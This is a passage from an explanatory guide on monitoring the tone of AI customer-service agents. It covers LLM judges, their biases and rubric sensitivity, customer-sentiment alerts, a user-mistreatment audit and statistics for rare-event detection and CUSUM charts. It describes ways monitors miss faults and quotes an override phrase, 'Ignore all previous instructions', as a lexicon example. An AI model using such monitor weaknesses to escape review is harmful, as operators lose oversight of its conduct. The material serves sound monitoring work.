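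Li and colleagues think the labels explain the gap, because the annotators knew what the speaker really thought of the performance. Someone who knows that the speaker disliked the recital can tell that "It was interesting" avoids saying so. This makes the result weaker evidence against the judge, but a live monitor can't look up what an agent "really" meant either.

*T-FIX* (2025) found a similar pattern when experts reviewed a language model's assessments of politeness cues. The experts mostly agreed with the model about "please" and "thank you", but disagreed more often about hedges such as "maybe" and about whether "we" expressed solidarity or referred to an institution.

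Indirect remarks aren't necessarily rude, but like sarcasm, they leave the listener to work out the speaker's attitude. Software judges may therefore be least accurate at detecting implied rudeness, the kind ChatGPT tended to use in the parking disputes, where 27% of its turns were implicitly impolite.

Condescension is probably hard for them too. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with three communication experts on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for rating scales that counts a two-point disagreement as four times as bad as a one-point one. Across 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.60 between Gemini and the experts and 0.58 among the experts.

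That overall result hides one important exception. It appears in the set with the longest conversations, whose six questions produced these results:

| To what extent did the supporter … | Experts with each other (median) | Gemini with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| shift the focus to themselves? | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| give unsolicited advice? | 0.69 | 0.66 |
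| validate the person's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Gemini was good at spotting questions and advice, which are easy to identify from the text. It was poor at recognising dismissal, the one item in the table that comes close to condescension. One reply that the experts considered dismissive began "Yea, we all wish things were different", which treats someone's bad experience as ordinary. An agent might dismiss a customer in the same way by saying "Lots of parcels are late at this time of year." An operator shouldn't assume that a judge that recognises kindness will also recognise a lack of it, although the exact figure is uncertain because the set contained only 50 conversations.

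### How rubric wording changes the verdict

Green, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, gave three OpenAI models the same 560 comments from YouTube and Twitter and changed only the instructions. The comments were objections to other people's posts, and the models had to sort them by tactic. These are the F1 scores for two of the seven tactics:

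| Tactic and model | Category names with examples | Definitions with examples | One category at a time, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical threat, GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Physical threat, GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.90 | Found none |
| Personal attack, GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Personal attack, GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Replacing category names with definitions helped GPT-4 find threats but made it worse at finding personal attacks. GPT-4o missed every threat when it had to answer yes or no and explain its answer, although GPT-4 did well with the same instructions. Those instructions differed from the others in several ways, so it isn't clear which change caused the failure.

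Newer models may be less fragile than these old ones, but a rubric that works with one model can still fail with its successor. An operator should therefore test every new combination of rubric and model on its reference set before relying on it.

Software seems to judge more accurately when the questions are narrow. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, used specific criteria for each conversation and compared 1,712 human verdicts with those of six LLM judges. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, well above most of the figures for empathy. The criteria didn't concern tone, which is harder to reduce to yes-or-no questions, but operators can borrow the approach. A rubric could replace "Is the agent condescending?" with "Does the agent point out that it has already explained something?" and "Does the agent comment on the customer's ability to follow instructions?"

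A judge should also see only the information it needs. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, telling the judge how the same human agent had performed in the past caused the most disruption, flipping up to 16.4% of its yes-or-no verdicts. Similarly, a judge told that an AI agent was rude last week may wrongly rate its later replies as rude. Explicit instructions to be fair improved consistency only modestly, so it is safer to leave the history out.

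The same research counted it as a fault if a verdict changed when "Can you" became "Could you please". That makes sense when the software is checking whether the agent confirmed an address, but the operator of a tone monitor may want the politeness score to change slightly.

### Judges with different scales and preferences

Two judges can agree about which agents are best and still give different scores. Ng and colleagues had four models grade the same complaint conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-4o mini, the weakest agent, averaged 2.41 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, 2.64 with GPT-5, 3.03 with Qwen3-32B and 3.15 with Llama 3.3 70B. An operator that investigated any agent averaging below 3 would therefore investigate GPT-4o mini if it used either of the first two judges, but not if it used either of the others.

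The same difference appears when the models are compared with three annotators, who rated how well the agent had treated the customer in 200 of the conversations. Llama ordered the conversations almost as well as GPT-5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5, where 1 would mean an identical order. But Llama's ratings were off by 0.70 points on average, twice GPT-5's 0.35. An operator can use a judge like Llama to decide which conversations to read first, but needs human labels to set the cut-off.

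The software judges that Singh and colleagues tested rated the user's experience about twice as high as the main human evaluator did. Disagreement among people doesn't explain this gap, because the three human evaluators' averages ranged only from 0.203 to 0.213 in retail calls where the agent had no extra information about the customer. Halving the judge's score would be only a rough correction, since the ratio between human and automatic scores varied somewhat between the study's set-ups.

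Judges may also favour text like their own. To test this, Ng and colleagues first put each judge's scores on a common scale by measuring how many standard deviations they were from that judge's average. They then subtracted the mean of the other three judges' scores. If one judge placed a conversation 1.0 standard deviations above average and the others placed it at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its preference would be:

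1.0 − (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.3

Each of the four judges had its highest average preference for conversations in which it had been the agent. The effect was largest for Llama, at 0.27 standard deviations, followed by Qwen at 0.19, DeepSeek at 0.15 and GPT-5 at 0.09.

These effects are real but fairly small, and judges don't always favor their own model family. DeepSeek favored GPT-5's conversations almost as much as its own (0.13), and GPT-5 rated GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, more harshly than the other judges did (−0.12). The method also can't show which judge is right, because a judge that disagrees with the other three may be the accurate one. Still, using a judge from a different developer than the agent's takes little effort and removes one reason to doubt the scores.

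After controlling for differences between agents and complaints, Ng and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave longer replies lower scores, especially for how the agent treated the customer. They take this as a sign that its scoring favored efficient communication. It may also mean that agents get lower scores for patient explanations that customers need.

### The limit set by human disagreement

No detector can agree perfectly with people who disagree with each other. Li and colleagues' two researchers gave the same politeness label to 43 of 52 messages, or 83%. With four categories of similar size, they would have agreed about 25% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

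κ = (0.83 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.77

The judge's 91% agreement rate covers only the 43 messages on which the researchers agreed, which were probably the easier ones. If it had matched a given researcher on half of the other nine, it would have agreed with that researcher on about 84% of all 52, almost the same as the researchers' agreement with each other. It would be suspicious if a judge were claimed to match one person's labels 98% of the time on a question like this, because the judge might have learned that person's quirks.

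On some questions the limit is much lower. When the same two researchers judged whether a rewritten message had kept its meaning, their kappa was only 0.14. A detector trained on either person's answers would score poorly when tested on the other's. Kumar and colleagues also found that Gemini tended to agree less with the experts on questions where the experts agreed less among themselves. An operator should therefore have at least two people label the same sample before testing any software. If they can't agree on what counts as curt, the operator should revise the written standard first.

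The operator must also decide whose ratings to rely on. Crowdworkers gave higher empathy ratings than experts on 18 of Kumar and colleagues' 21 questions, and their ratings were less consistent than the experts'. But for some conversations the researchers also had ratings from the people who had received the support, who agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts on six of nine questions. Kumar and colleagues point out that politeness towards the researchers may have inflated both the crowdworkers' and the recipients' ratings. Experts may also notice faults that don't bother the person in the conversation. A company that wants to know how customers feel should ask some of them, as well as its quality team.

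A single accuracy figure can depend heavily on where the tester splits a scale into yes and no. On one seven-point question, the F1 score between an expert and the crowdworkers ranged from 45% to 94.7%, depending only on where Kumar and colleagues divided the scale. A buyer who sees only the higher figure would be misled, so it makes sense to ask for the cut-off, the number of rude messages in the test and the agreement between the human labellers.

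### Voice agents

Software can judge the tone of a spoken conversation from the sound itself or from a transcript. Speech recognition produces the transcript, and the operator then uses any of the methods above. A misheard word can reverse the meaning, as when "I can't help you" becomes "I can help you", and the transcript loses the intonation that often reveals sarcasm.

Many voice agents write their replies as text before a speech engine reads them aloud. The operator can score that text directly, so speech-recognition errors affect only the customer's side. This doesn't work for models that produce speech without writing text first.

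Errors in recognizing the customer's speech still matter, because an agent that mishears a question may politely answer the wrong one. Singh and colleagues measured how often agents achieved the customer's goal despite recognition errors. In telecom calls where the agent had no extra information about the customer, the main human evaluator's average was 0.055, while GPT-4.1's was about 0.32. GPT-4.1 apparently missed many failures that the evaluator noticed. The human evaluators compared each call with a text version and an ideal version, which took about 24 to 36 minutes per case. A transcript may therefore read as polite even when the customer had to keep repeating themselves.

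Speech emotion recognition software estimates emotion from the sound of a voice. It cuts the recording into very short slices and measures properties such as pitch and loudness. A classifier trained on labelled recordings then converts these measurements into an emotion, such as anger, or into separate scores for how agitated and how pleasant the speaker sounds. Agitation is generally easier to detect than pleasantness, and people often speak loudly and quickly when they are either delighted or angry, so the software can mistake delight for anger. Background noise, a poor phone line or an unfamiliar accent can also distort the result. Software trained on recordings of actors may miss emotions on real calls, where they can sound less obvious.

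An AI agent's tone of voice may not match its words, because a speech engine produces the sound. The engine might read "As I have now explained three times" in a bright, friendly voice, and a detector that analyzes only the sound would miss the rudeness. An update to the engine could also make a considerate apology sound bored, which wouldn't show in a transcript.

An operator can check for both problems by having the engine read a fixed set of courteous and curt sentences after every update. People should label the first recordings so that the operator can tell whether the detector agrees with human listeners. It also makes sense to send a reviewer the replies from live calls where the two methods disagree, such as a "Wonderful" that looks warm in the transcript but sounds flat in the recording.

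## Whether customers' mood reveals the agent's tone

Many commercial tools measure the customer's mood instead of measuring the agent's tone directly. Google's Agent Assist, for example, gives each customer message a sentiment score from −1 to 1 and alerts a human supervisor when a score meets a rule the operator has set. The sample rules in Google Cloud's *User guide* to supervising human agents raise an alert when sentiment falls below −0.01, just below neutral. An operator would probably choose a lower threshold, since a message like "My parcel hasn't arrived" could trigger an alert at −0.01 before the agent has replied.

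The same rules work for AI agents. Google Cloud's *User guide* to supervising them suggests a test in which you call the agent, "express negative sentiments" and check that the call appears on the dashboard. The call could appear there even if the agent was perfectly polite, because the score measures only the caller's mood.

### What a falling score can mean

An operator that treats a fall in the customer's mood as a sign of a rude agent has to rule out several other explanations:

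- **The customer arrived angry.** The parcel may be a week late and this may be the third call about it.
- **The policy or the outcome caused the anger.** "I'm sorry, but we can't refund opened items" is polite and unwelcome.
- **The agent made a mistake.** It may have courteously answered the wrong question.
- **The customer's anger came first and changed the agent's tone.** The agent may really have been curt, but its curtness didn't start the trouble.

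Users seem to get angry at chatbots much more often over mistakes than over tone. The Chinese-language news article *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports an analysis by the company Searchable of millions of messages from US users to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Ignored instructions, wrong answers and misunderstandings accounted for 52% of hostile messages. Only 8% followed a safety refusal or a lecture, the category closest to tone. The article doesn't explain how Searchable identified the causes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

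A rude agent may also leave the customer's mood score unchanged, because some customers stay polite and others leave without replying. Among the minority of chats that customers rated in Alibaba's experiment, AI chats that raised no alert still got lower average ratings than similar chats with human agents.

A sentiment score also can't fall until the customer has written or said something negative, yet Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* says that supervisors can step in "before a customer becomes frustrated". At Alibaba, the software detected frustration in 954 of the matched AI chats, and Wang and colleagues found that these alerts tended to come late in the conversation. The 954 chats were rated 0.928 points lower on the five-point scale than similar chats handled entirely by people, and the customers were 6 percentage points more likely to get in touch again about the same problem.

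Late alerts may not explain that whole gap. Some of it came from how the chats were chosen. The software picked out these chats because the customer had become frustrated, while the comparison chats were similar only at the start and must have included many customers who stayed calm.

### Two detectors that found different users

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) audited 777,453 English conversations between people and 25 chatbot models from April to August 2023. Most of the data came from public sites where visitors try out and compare models, and some visitors came to provoke them. The rates it found therefore can't be applied to customer service, but the audit shows how easily an operator could misread its own counts of hostile customers.

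Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors on about 1.5 million user messages. The first was a lexicon with eight categories of hostile or coercive language, such as insults, threats and "ignore all previous instructions". The second was the set of harassment and hate labels that OpenAI's moderation service had given the same messages. Their results overlapped very little:

| | Moderation service flagged it | Moderation service did not |
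|---|---|---|
| Lexicon flagged it | 3,240 | 28,515 |
| Lexicon did not | 13,244 | 1,453,474 |

The detectors gave the same verdict on 97.21% of messages, which sounds excellent. But both flagged so few messages that they would have agreed on 96.83% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.9721 − 0.9683) ÷ (1 − 0.9683) ≈ 0.12

The detectors' agreement is very weak because they mostly found different things. The moderation service detected toxic content, including requests for racist jokes, whether or not the user was attacking the model. The lexicon also caught attempts to pressure the model, which may contain no toxic words.

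Zeng and colleagues then checked the lexicon's precision, using an LLM judge on up to 80 flagged messages per category. A flag counted as correct only if the user was speaking in their own voice and addressing the model:

| Category | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak coercion (pressing a model to drop its rules) | "Ignore all previous instructions" | 82.4% |
| Sexual coercion | Demands for explicit content | 73.1% |
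| Threats | "Shut up or I'll delete you" | 49.3% |
| Deceptive manipulation | "I work for OpenAI" | 39.1% |
| Insults | "You're useless" | 30.0% |
| Demands | "Just answer the question" | 16.5% |
| Profanity | Any listed swear word | 11.5% |
| Identity hate | Attacks on a religion or ethnic group | 1.3% |

The researchers treated the identity-hate results as noise. Profanity matters more for customer service, but nearly nine in ten profanity flags were wrong. Many hostile-looking words came from pasted text or fiction, or were aimed at somebody else. For example, "This kettle is a piece of crap" would match both the profanity and the insult patterns, although the customer is angry with the kettle.

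One of the researchers relabelled 55 of the profanity flags without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 91% of them. Nobody checked the other lexicon categories this way.

Precision also changes the overall count. About 39.5% of the messages flagged only by the lexicon were real mistreatment of the model, as were 35.0% of those flagged by both detectors and 8.1% of those flagged only by the moderation service. Applying those shares to the table gives:

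(28,515 × 0.395 + 3,240 × 0.350 + 13,244 × 0.081) ÷ 1,498,473 ≈ 0.9%

The uncorrected figure was 3.0%, more than three times the corrected one. The corrected figure still leaves out any mistreatment that both detectors missed. In a check of 29 unflagged messages, 4 contained mistreatment, but that sample is too small to estimate how much the detectors missed overall.

### Hostility before the first reply

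Some models received far more abuse than others. The moderation service labeled users as hostile in 0.54% of conversations with Anthropic's claude-1 and 7.21% of those with fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. This 13-fold difference might seem to suggest that the second model was infuriating people.

Zeng and colleagues tested this by separating each user's first message from the later ones. Users write the first message before the model replies, so the model's replies in that conversation can't have provoked any hostility in it.

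| Hostile user messages | Lowest model | Highest model | Ratio | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 0.20% | 7.03% | 36 | 1.14 |
| After a reply | 0.34% | 2.26% | 7 | 0.44 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a higher figure means that the models differed more. The differences were largest in users' opening messages, before the models had replied. Many users had pasted the same openings, which exaggerated the differences, but removing the duplicates still left a 15-fold range and a coefficient of 0.88. Most of the difference between models therefore came from who used them and what those users wanted to do.

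The data can't show how this happened. Hostile people may have preferred certain models, or the same people may have written harsher opening messages to those models. The seven-fold difference after replies also can't be attributed to provocation alone, because people who begin with abuse often continue. The odds that the lexicon flagged a message were about 27 times as high when it had flagged the previous message as when it had not.

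A company could make the same mistake with its own agents. If one agent handles cancellations and another gives opening hours, the first will hear from angrier customers even if both use the same model and are equally polite. The company would see this if it compared customers' first messages before rewriting the cancellation agent's instructions.

Still, some anger does develop during conversations. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the lexicon detected insults, threats, profanity or identity hate in 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. Zeng and colleagues followed the same conversations throughout, so calmer users leaving early can't explain the rise. An agent's tenth reply should be compared with other late replies, because customers' mood may be worse by then anyway.

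### Why apologies come before hostility

Zeng and colleagues also examined what users wrote immediately after the model apologised. The lexicon flagged 3.16% of these messages, compared with 1.66% of messages after other replies.

They expressed the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

(0.0316 ÷ 0.9684) ÷ (0.0166 ÷ 0.9834) ≈ 1.9

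The ratio fell to 1.56 after adjusting for refusals, expressions of uncertainty, and the reply's length and place in the conversation. It fell to 1.25 after also adjusting for whether the user's previous message was hostile. The ratios were higher with the moderation labels, at 2.19 and 1.64. The link appeared in 20 of the 23 models with enough data, so it wasn't due to a few unusual models.

The lexicon's "demands" category could have created the link artificially, because it includes "stop apologizing", which people mostly write after an apology. But when the researchers dropped that category, along with profanity and identity hate, the odds ratio rose from 1.56 to 1.69.

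Across models, the relationship was reversed, and models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies (correlation −0.47, 95% confidence interval −0.74 to −0.08). Their apology rates were almost unrelated to hostility in first messages.

Both findings can be true at once, as these invented figures show:

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an apology | 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
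| Hostile messages after an apology | 6 of 300 (2%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Hostile messages after other replies | 7 of 700 (1%) | 27 of 900 (3%) |
| Hostile messages after all replies | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) |

For each model, users are hostile twice as often after an apology as after other replies. Model A apologises three times as often as Model B but receives less than half as much hostility, because its users are less hostile after every kind of reply.

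Neither pattern proves that apologies cause or prevent anger. Models tend to apologise when something has gone wrong, and the mistake, rather than the apology, may annoy the user. Zeng and colleagues suspect that empty apologies make things worse. In a small sample of genuine apologies, 57% came with a refusal or without a real answer. Across models, better-trained ones may both apologise more often and make fewer annoying mistakes.

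An operator can run an experiment to test whether an apology changes how customers reply. Whenever its agent has to correct a delivery date, it could randomly send either "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong date. It's Tuesday" or "I gave you the wrong date. It's Tuesday." The mistake and the correction are the same, so a lasting difference in customers' replies would come from the apology. Until an operator has run this experiment, the audit is a poor reason to stop its agent apologising.

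### Experiments on customer anger

Experiments with chatbots suggest that the outcome can matter more than the agent's manner. *AI Chatbots*, a conference paper about online shopping, compared customers' reactions to more and less humanlike chatbots. When the service ended badly, for example with a failed payment, customers were highly aggressive towards both kinds. When the chatbot responded inappropriately along the way, they were more aggressive towards the more humanlike one.

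The customer's earlier mood also affects how the agent comes across. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) describes an analysis of nearly 35,000 chats with a mobile phone company's chatbot, which found that the bot's humanlike appearance lowered satisfaction among angry customers. The researchers think a humanlike chatbot leads people to expect more help than it can give. Friendly small talk that suits a calm customer might therefore irritate an angry one, and a tone monitor that checked only the agent's words would rate it the same in both cases.

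In *Chatbots and service failure*, Huang and Dootson (2022) studied when a chatbot's failure leads to customer aggression. According to a summary from Dootson's university, Queensland University of Technology, customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned only late in the chat, after the failure, that a human employee could help. Dootson recommends mentioning this option early.

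But the effect reversed among customers who felt highly involved in the service, who were more likely to react aggressively if the offer came early. Dootson suggests that these customers value a relationship with the company, so they may take an early offer to mean that the company had staff available but chose to start them with a chatbot. An operator that changed the timing of the offer could therefore see customers' mood improve in one group and worsen in another, even if the agent stayed just as courteous.

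Field experiments that vary an AI agent's tone are rare. In *Persuasive or Neutral?*, Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025) report one on a travel-planning website with 282 users. They randomly assigned each user an enthusiastic agent that used emojis, a "neutral expressionless" agent, or an agent with no instructions about tone.

A larger share of users' words were positive with the neutral agent than with the enthusiastic one. People who talked to the enthusiastic agent also wrote longer messages, by about 11 words on average. This could explain part of the difference, because adding practical details lowers the share of positive words. One "love" is 10% of a ten-word message but 5% of a twenty-word message, even if the user is just as happy.

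There are other reasons to doubt the result. The researchers compared 28 features of users' language, so one or two would probably have differed by chance. The median user also sent only two messages, and must have written the first before seeing any reply. Still, the experiment shows that users don't necessarily write more warmly to a warmer agent. None of the three agents was meant to be rude, so the experiment can't show how customers respond to rudeness.

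### Measuring the change after a reply

Customers' mood becomes more useful when the operator measures how it changes after each reply. The calculation needs the customer's score just before the agent's message and just after it:

change in mood = score after the reply − score before the reply

The operator then compares that change with the change among similar customers who had similar problems. Suppose it has rewritten its agent's instructions and wants to know whether refund refusals now sound colder. These invented scores use Google's scale:

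| Customers refused a refund | Before the refusal | After the refusal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| New instructions | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

A refusal lowers customers' mood by 0.2 even with the old instructions, so only the extra fall of 0.3 under the new instructions needs explaining. An alert set at −0.5 would have gone off for the average customer under the new instructions, but it would not have separated this extra fall from the effect of the refusal itself.

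Each message must have its own score. Google also provides a moving average for the conversation so far, but this smooths out sudden changes. In one example in Google Cloud's guide, a customer message scores 0.001 and the next scores −1.0, the lowest possible score, yet the moving average is only about −0.5.

Comparisons between agents need to match customers on starting mood, because it limits how far their scores can move. A customer who starts at −0.9 can hardly score lower and may well calm down, while a cheerful customer's score can drop a lot. An agent that mostly hears from furious customers could therefore appear soothing just because their scores tend to recover.

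Wang and colleagues show how to find comparable conversations. They used a language model to score each customer's first message for negative feeling, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severe), and for urgency, from 1 to 3. They combined these scores with the type of problem, the customer's history and the worker's past performance to estimate how likely each chat was to belong to the AI group. They then paired each AI chat with a human-handled one that had a similar estimate.

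Matching chats on mood alone would have missed important differences in their subjects. The AI chats that later triggered a frustration alert began with an average negative-feeling score of 1.73, barely above the 1.66 for chats that needed no intervention. But complaints made up 4.5% of the first group and 0.3% of the second, and after-sales problems made up 10.8% and 3.0%.

The operator should match conversations on things the agent couldn't have influenced, such as the customer's first message, the type of problem and a fixed refund policy. It should not match on the final length of the conversation, because a rude agent may drive customers away early, and comparing only short conversations would hide that effect. If the agent decides who gets a refund, the operator should also compare refusal rates, since a harsher agent may refuse more people.

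Customers who leave need to be counted separately because they have no score after the last reply. If an agent drives the unhappiest customers away, the average score of those who remain can rise. The operator can record how often each kind of reply is followed by silence, a request for a human agent or another contact about the same problem within a week. Silence is ambiguous, since a customer whose problem is solved may also close the chat.

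Even careful matching can miss a difference, such as a delivery delay that affected only customers served under the new instructions. Randomly assigning customers to the old or new instructions deals with this better. Customers' mood could still fall because the new wording is unclear rather than rude, so someone has to read the replies that came before the largest falls.

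## Why rare rudeness is hard to count, and how to detect a change

Imagine an agent that sends a million messages a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its operator uses a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. Those figures sound respectable, but on an average day nearly all the alerts would be wrong:

| Hypothetical day | Messages | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 90 |
| Acceptable | 999,900 | 9,999 |
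| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

precision = 90 ÷ 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable messages, but acceptable messages outnumber hostile ones by about 10,000 to 1. Reading every alert at one minute each would take 168 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

The same detector would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set that was half hostile. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little unless hostility was about as rare in the supplier's test set as it is in the operator's traffic.

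A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more hostile messages. Suppose it caught half of the hostile messages, 50 a day, and flagged only 1 in 10,000 acceptable ones. The operator would get 150 alerts a day, a third of them real.

### Adding a second check

Another option is to have an LLM judge recheck each alert. Suppose the judge has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it will confirm 81 of the 90 hostile messages and about 200 of the 9,999 acceptable ones:

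81 ÷ (81 + 200) ≈ 29%

One person could read those 281 alerts in under five hours. The two checks together would catch 81% of the hostile messages.

Independence means the judge is no more likely to be wrong about a message when the detector was wrong about it. This is often untrue. The detector's false alerts will include many messages that are hard to judge, such as "I'm sorry our driver called you an idiot", while the judge's 2% rate was probably measured on ordinary messages. If the judge wrongly confirmed 30% of the false alerts, about 3,000 would remain and precision would be only 2.6%.

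Some evidence suggests that different judges struggle with the same questions. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared three Google models as judges of AI-written answers. The cheapest model also did poorly on the qualities on which the two stronger models agreed least, such as verbosity. Judges from different developers might share fewer weaknesses.

The operator can measure the overlap by having people label only a few hundred of the first detector's alerts. Almost all of those alerts are false, so the labels will show how often the judge confirms a false alert.

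### Correcting the count

Sometimes the operator only needs to know how many messages are hostile, not which ones. The flagged rate mixes true and false alerts:

flagged rate = recall × hostile rate + false positive rate × (1 − hostile rate)

Solving this for the hostile rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

hostile rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

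For the hypothetical agent, it recovers the right answer of 1 in 10,000:

(0.010089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001

The trouble is that the operator has to know the false positive rate almost exactly. This is what happens if it assumes 1% and is slightly wrong:

| Actual false positive rate | Alerts per day | Estimated hostile messages per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 9,089 | about −1,020 |
| 1.0% | 10,089 | 100 |
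| 1.1% | 11,089 | about 1,220 |

The formula can give a negative number of hostile messages, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to correct a classifier's counts, replaced negative results with zero. This is reasonable, but a zero on a dashboard could wrongly reassure a manager, so it makes sense to show the uncorrected result too.

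Labelling more messages won't solve this, because measuring a 1% false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 3.8 million human-labelled messages, and even that margin of error is as large as the rate of hostile messages.

The formula works much better for common faults. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine it with a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimated recall and false positive rate. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers were enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width would be useful if 30% of an agent's replies were curt, but it is 1,000 times the hypothetical agent's rate of hostile replies.

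Lee and colleagues also worked out when having people label a random sample is better than using a judge. Suppose a judge is equally accurate on good and bad messages and can score any number of them. For a fault in 1 message in 10,000, their formula implies that the judge must be right about 99.99% of the time to beat the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested met the equivalent condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

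Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the formula's denominator, recall minus the false positive rate, because a small value magnifies every error. The hypothetical detector passes this check easily with 0.89, but its correction still fails because the numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers.

Fiedler also warns about comparing two models. One judge scored 0.38 on this measure for one model's answers to biology questions but only 0.09 for another's, so using the same error rates for both could make the worse one look better. An operator comparing an old agent with a new one should therefore measure the detector's errors on each.

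No formula can correct for a detector that never raises an alert. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, in which human review confirmed 23 defects. The gate wasn't connected to the quality scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of those notes made the gate fail a conversation. An operator can check for this fault by sending a plainly hostile test message through the monitor.

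### What a random sample can show

People can also read messages picked at random, which avoids the detector's errors. If the hostile rate is *r*, the chance that *n* messages include no hostile ones is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly:

upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 messages with no hostile ones, the limit is 1 in 1,000. That sample would not rule out the hypothetical agent sending 1,000 hostile messages a day, ten times the real number. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 messages with no hostile ones.

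This also assumes that reviewers always recognise hostility. When Zhang and colleagues had two people check the same 80 conversations for defects, one flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. If reviewers missed a third of hostile messages, the limit after 3,000 would rise to 1.5 in 1,000.

A detector's recall is even harder to check this way. The hypothetical detector leaves 989,911 messages unflagged each day, including 10 hostile ones. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and find nothing hostile, there could be about 990 hostile messages among the rest. The detector catches 90, so its recall could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. The operator can test recall by adding invented rude messages, but these may be easier to detect than real ones.

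Small samples are still useful for common faults and for checking the detector's verdicts. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people review about 300 automatically generated recommendation explanations each week. The sample contains fixed shares of explanations that an LLM judge passed, sent back for revision or rejected, so the team can compare weeks. An operator could sample flagged and unflagged messages in the same way, but would have to weight each group by its share of traffic to estimate an overall rate.

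### Detecting a change with a cumulative-sum chart

An operator that can't count hostile messages may still be able to tell when they increase. If the detector's error rates stay the same, the number of false alerts stays fairly steady, and extra hostile messages raise the total number of alerts.

The background makes small changes hard to see. Word counts have much less background, which is one reason the rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" stood out. Suppose the hypothetical agent's daily alerts average 10,089 with a standard deviation of 100, about what chance alone would produce. If hostile messages tripled to 300 a day, the detector would raise about 178 more alerts, or 1.8 standard deviations. A common rule is to investigate any day more than three standard deviations from the average, so most days would not be investigated despite the increase.

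A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day. The operator first converts each day's total into standard deviations from the average, *y*, and then updates a running sum, *C*:

*C* today = the larger of 0 and (*C* yesterday + *y* today − *k*)

The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up. The chart raises an alarm when *C* passes a limit, *h*. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets *k* to half the shift the operator wants to catch quickly. To catch a shift of one standard deviation, it uses a *k* of 0.5 and an *h* of 5.

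In this hypothetical example, hostile messages triple on day 5:

| Day | Alerts | *y* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,049 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10,159 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10,069 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 10,119 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10,279 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 10,219 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 10,309 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 10,239 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 10,299 | 2.1 | **6.5, alarm** |
| 10 | 10,259 | 1.7 | 7.7 |

The alarm comes on day 9, although no single day's count exceeds the three-standard-deviation limit of 10,389. By the end of day 9, the agent has sent 1,000 more hostile messages than usual.

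A lower *h* would bring the alarm forward but cause more false ones. The chapter gives the average wait for an alarm with these settings, for a chart that watches for both rises and falls:

| Size of the change | CUSUM | Three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 465 days | 370 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 10.4 days | 43.9 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.0 days | 6.3 days |
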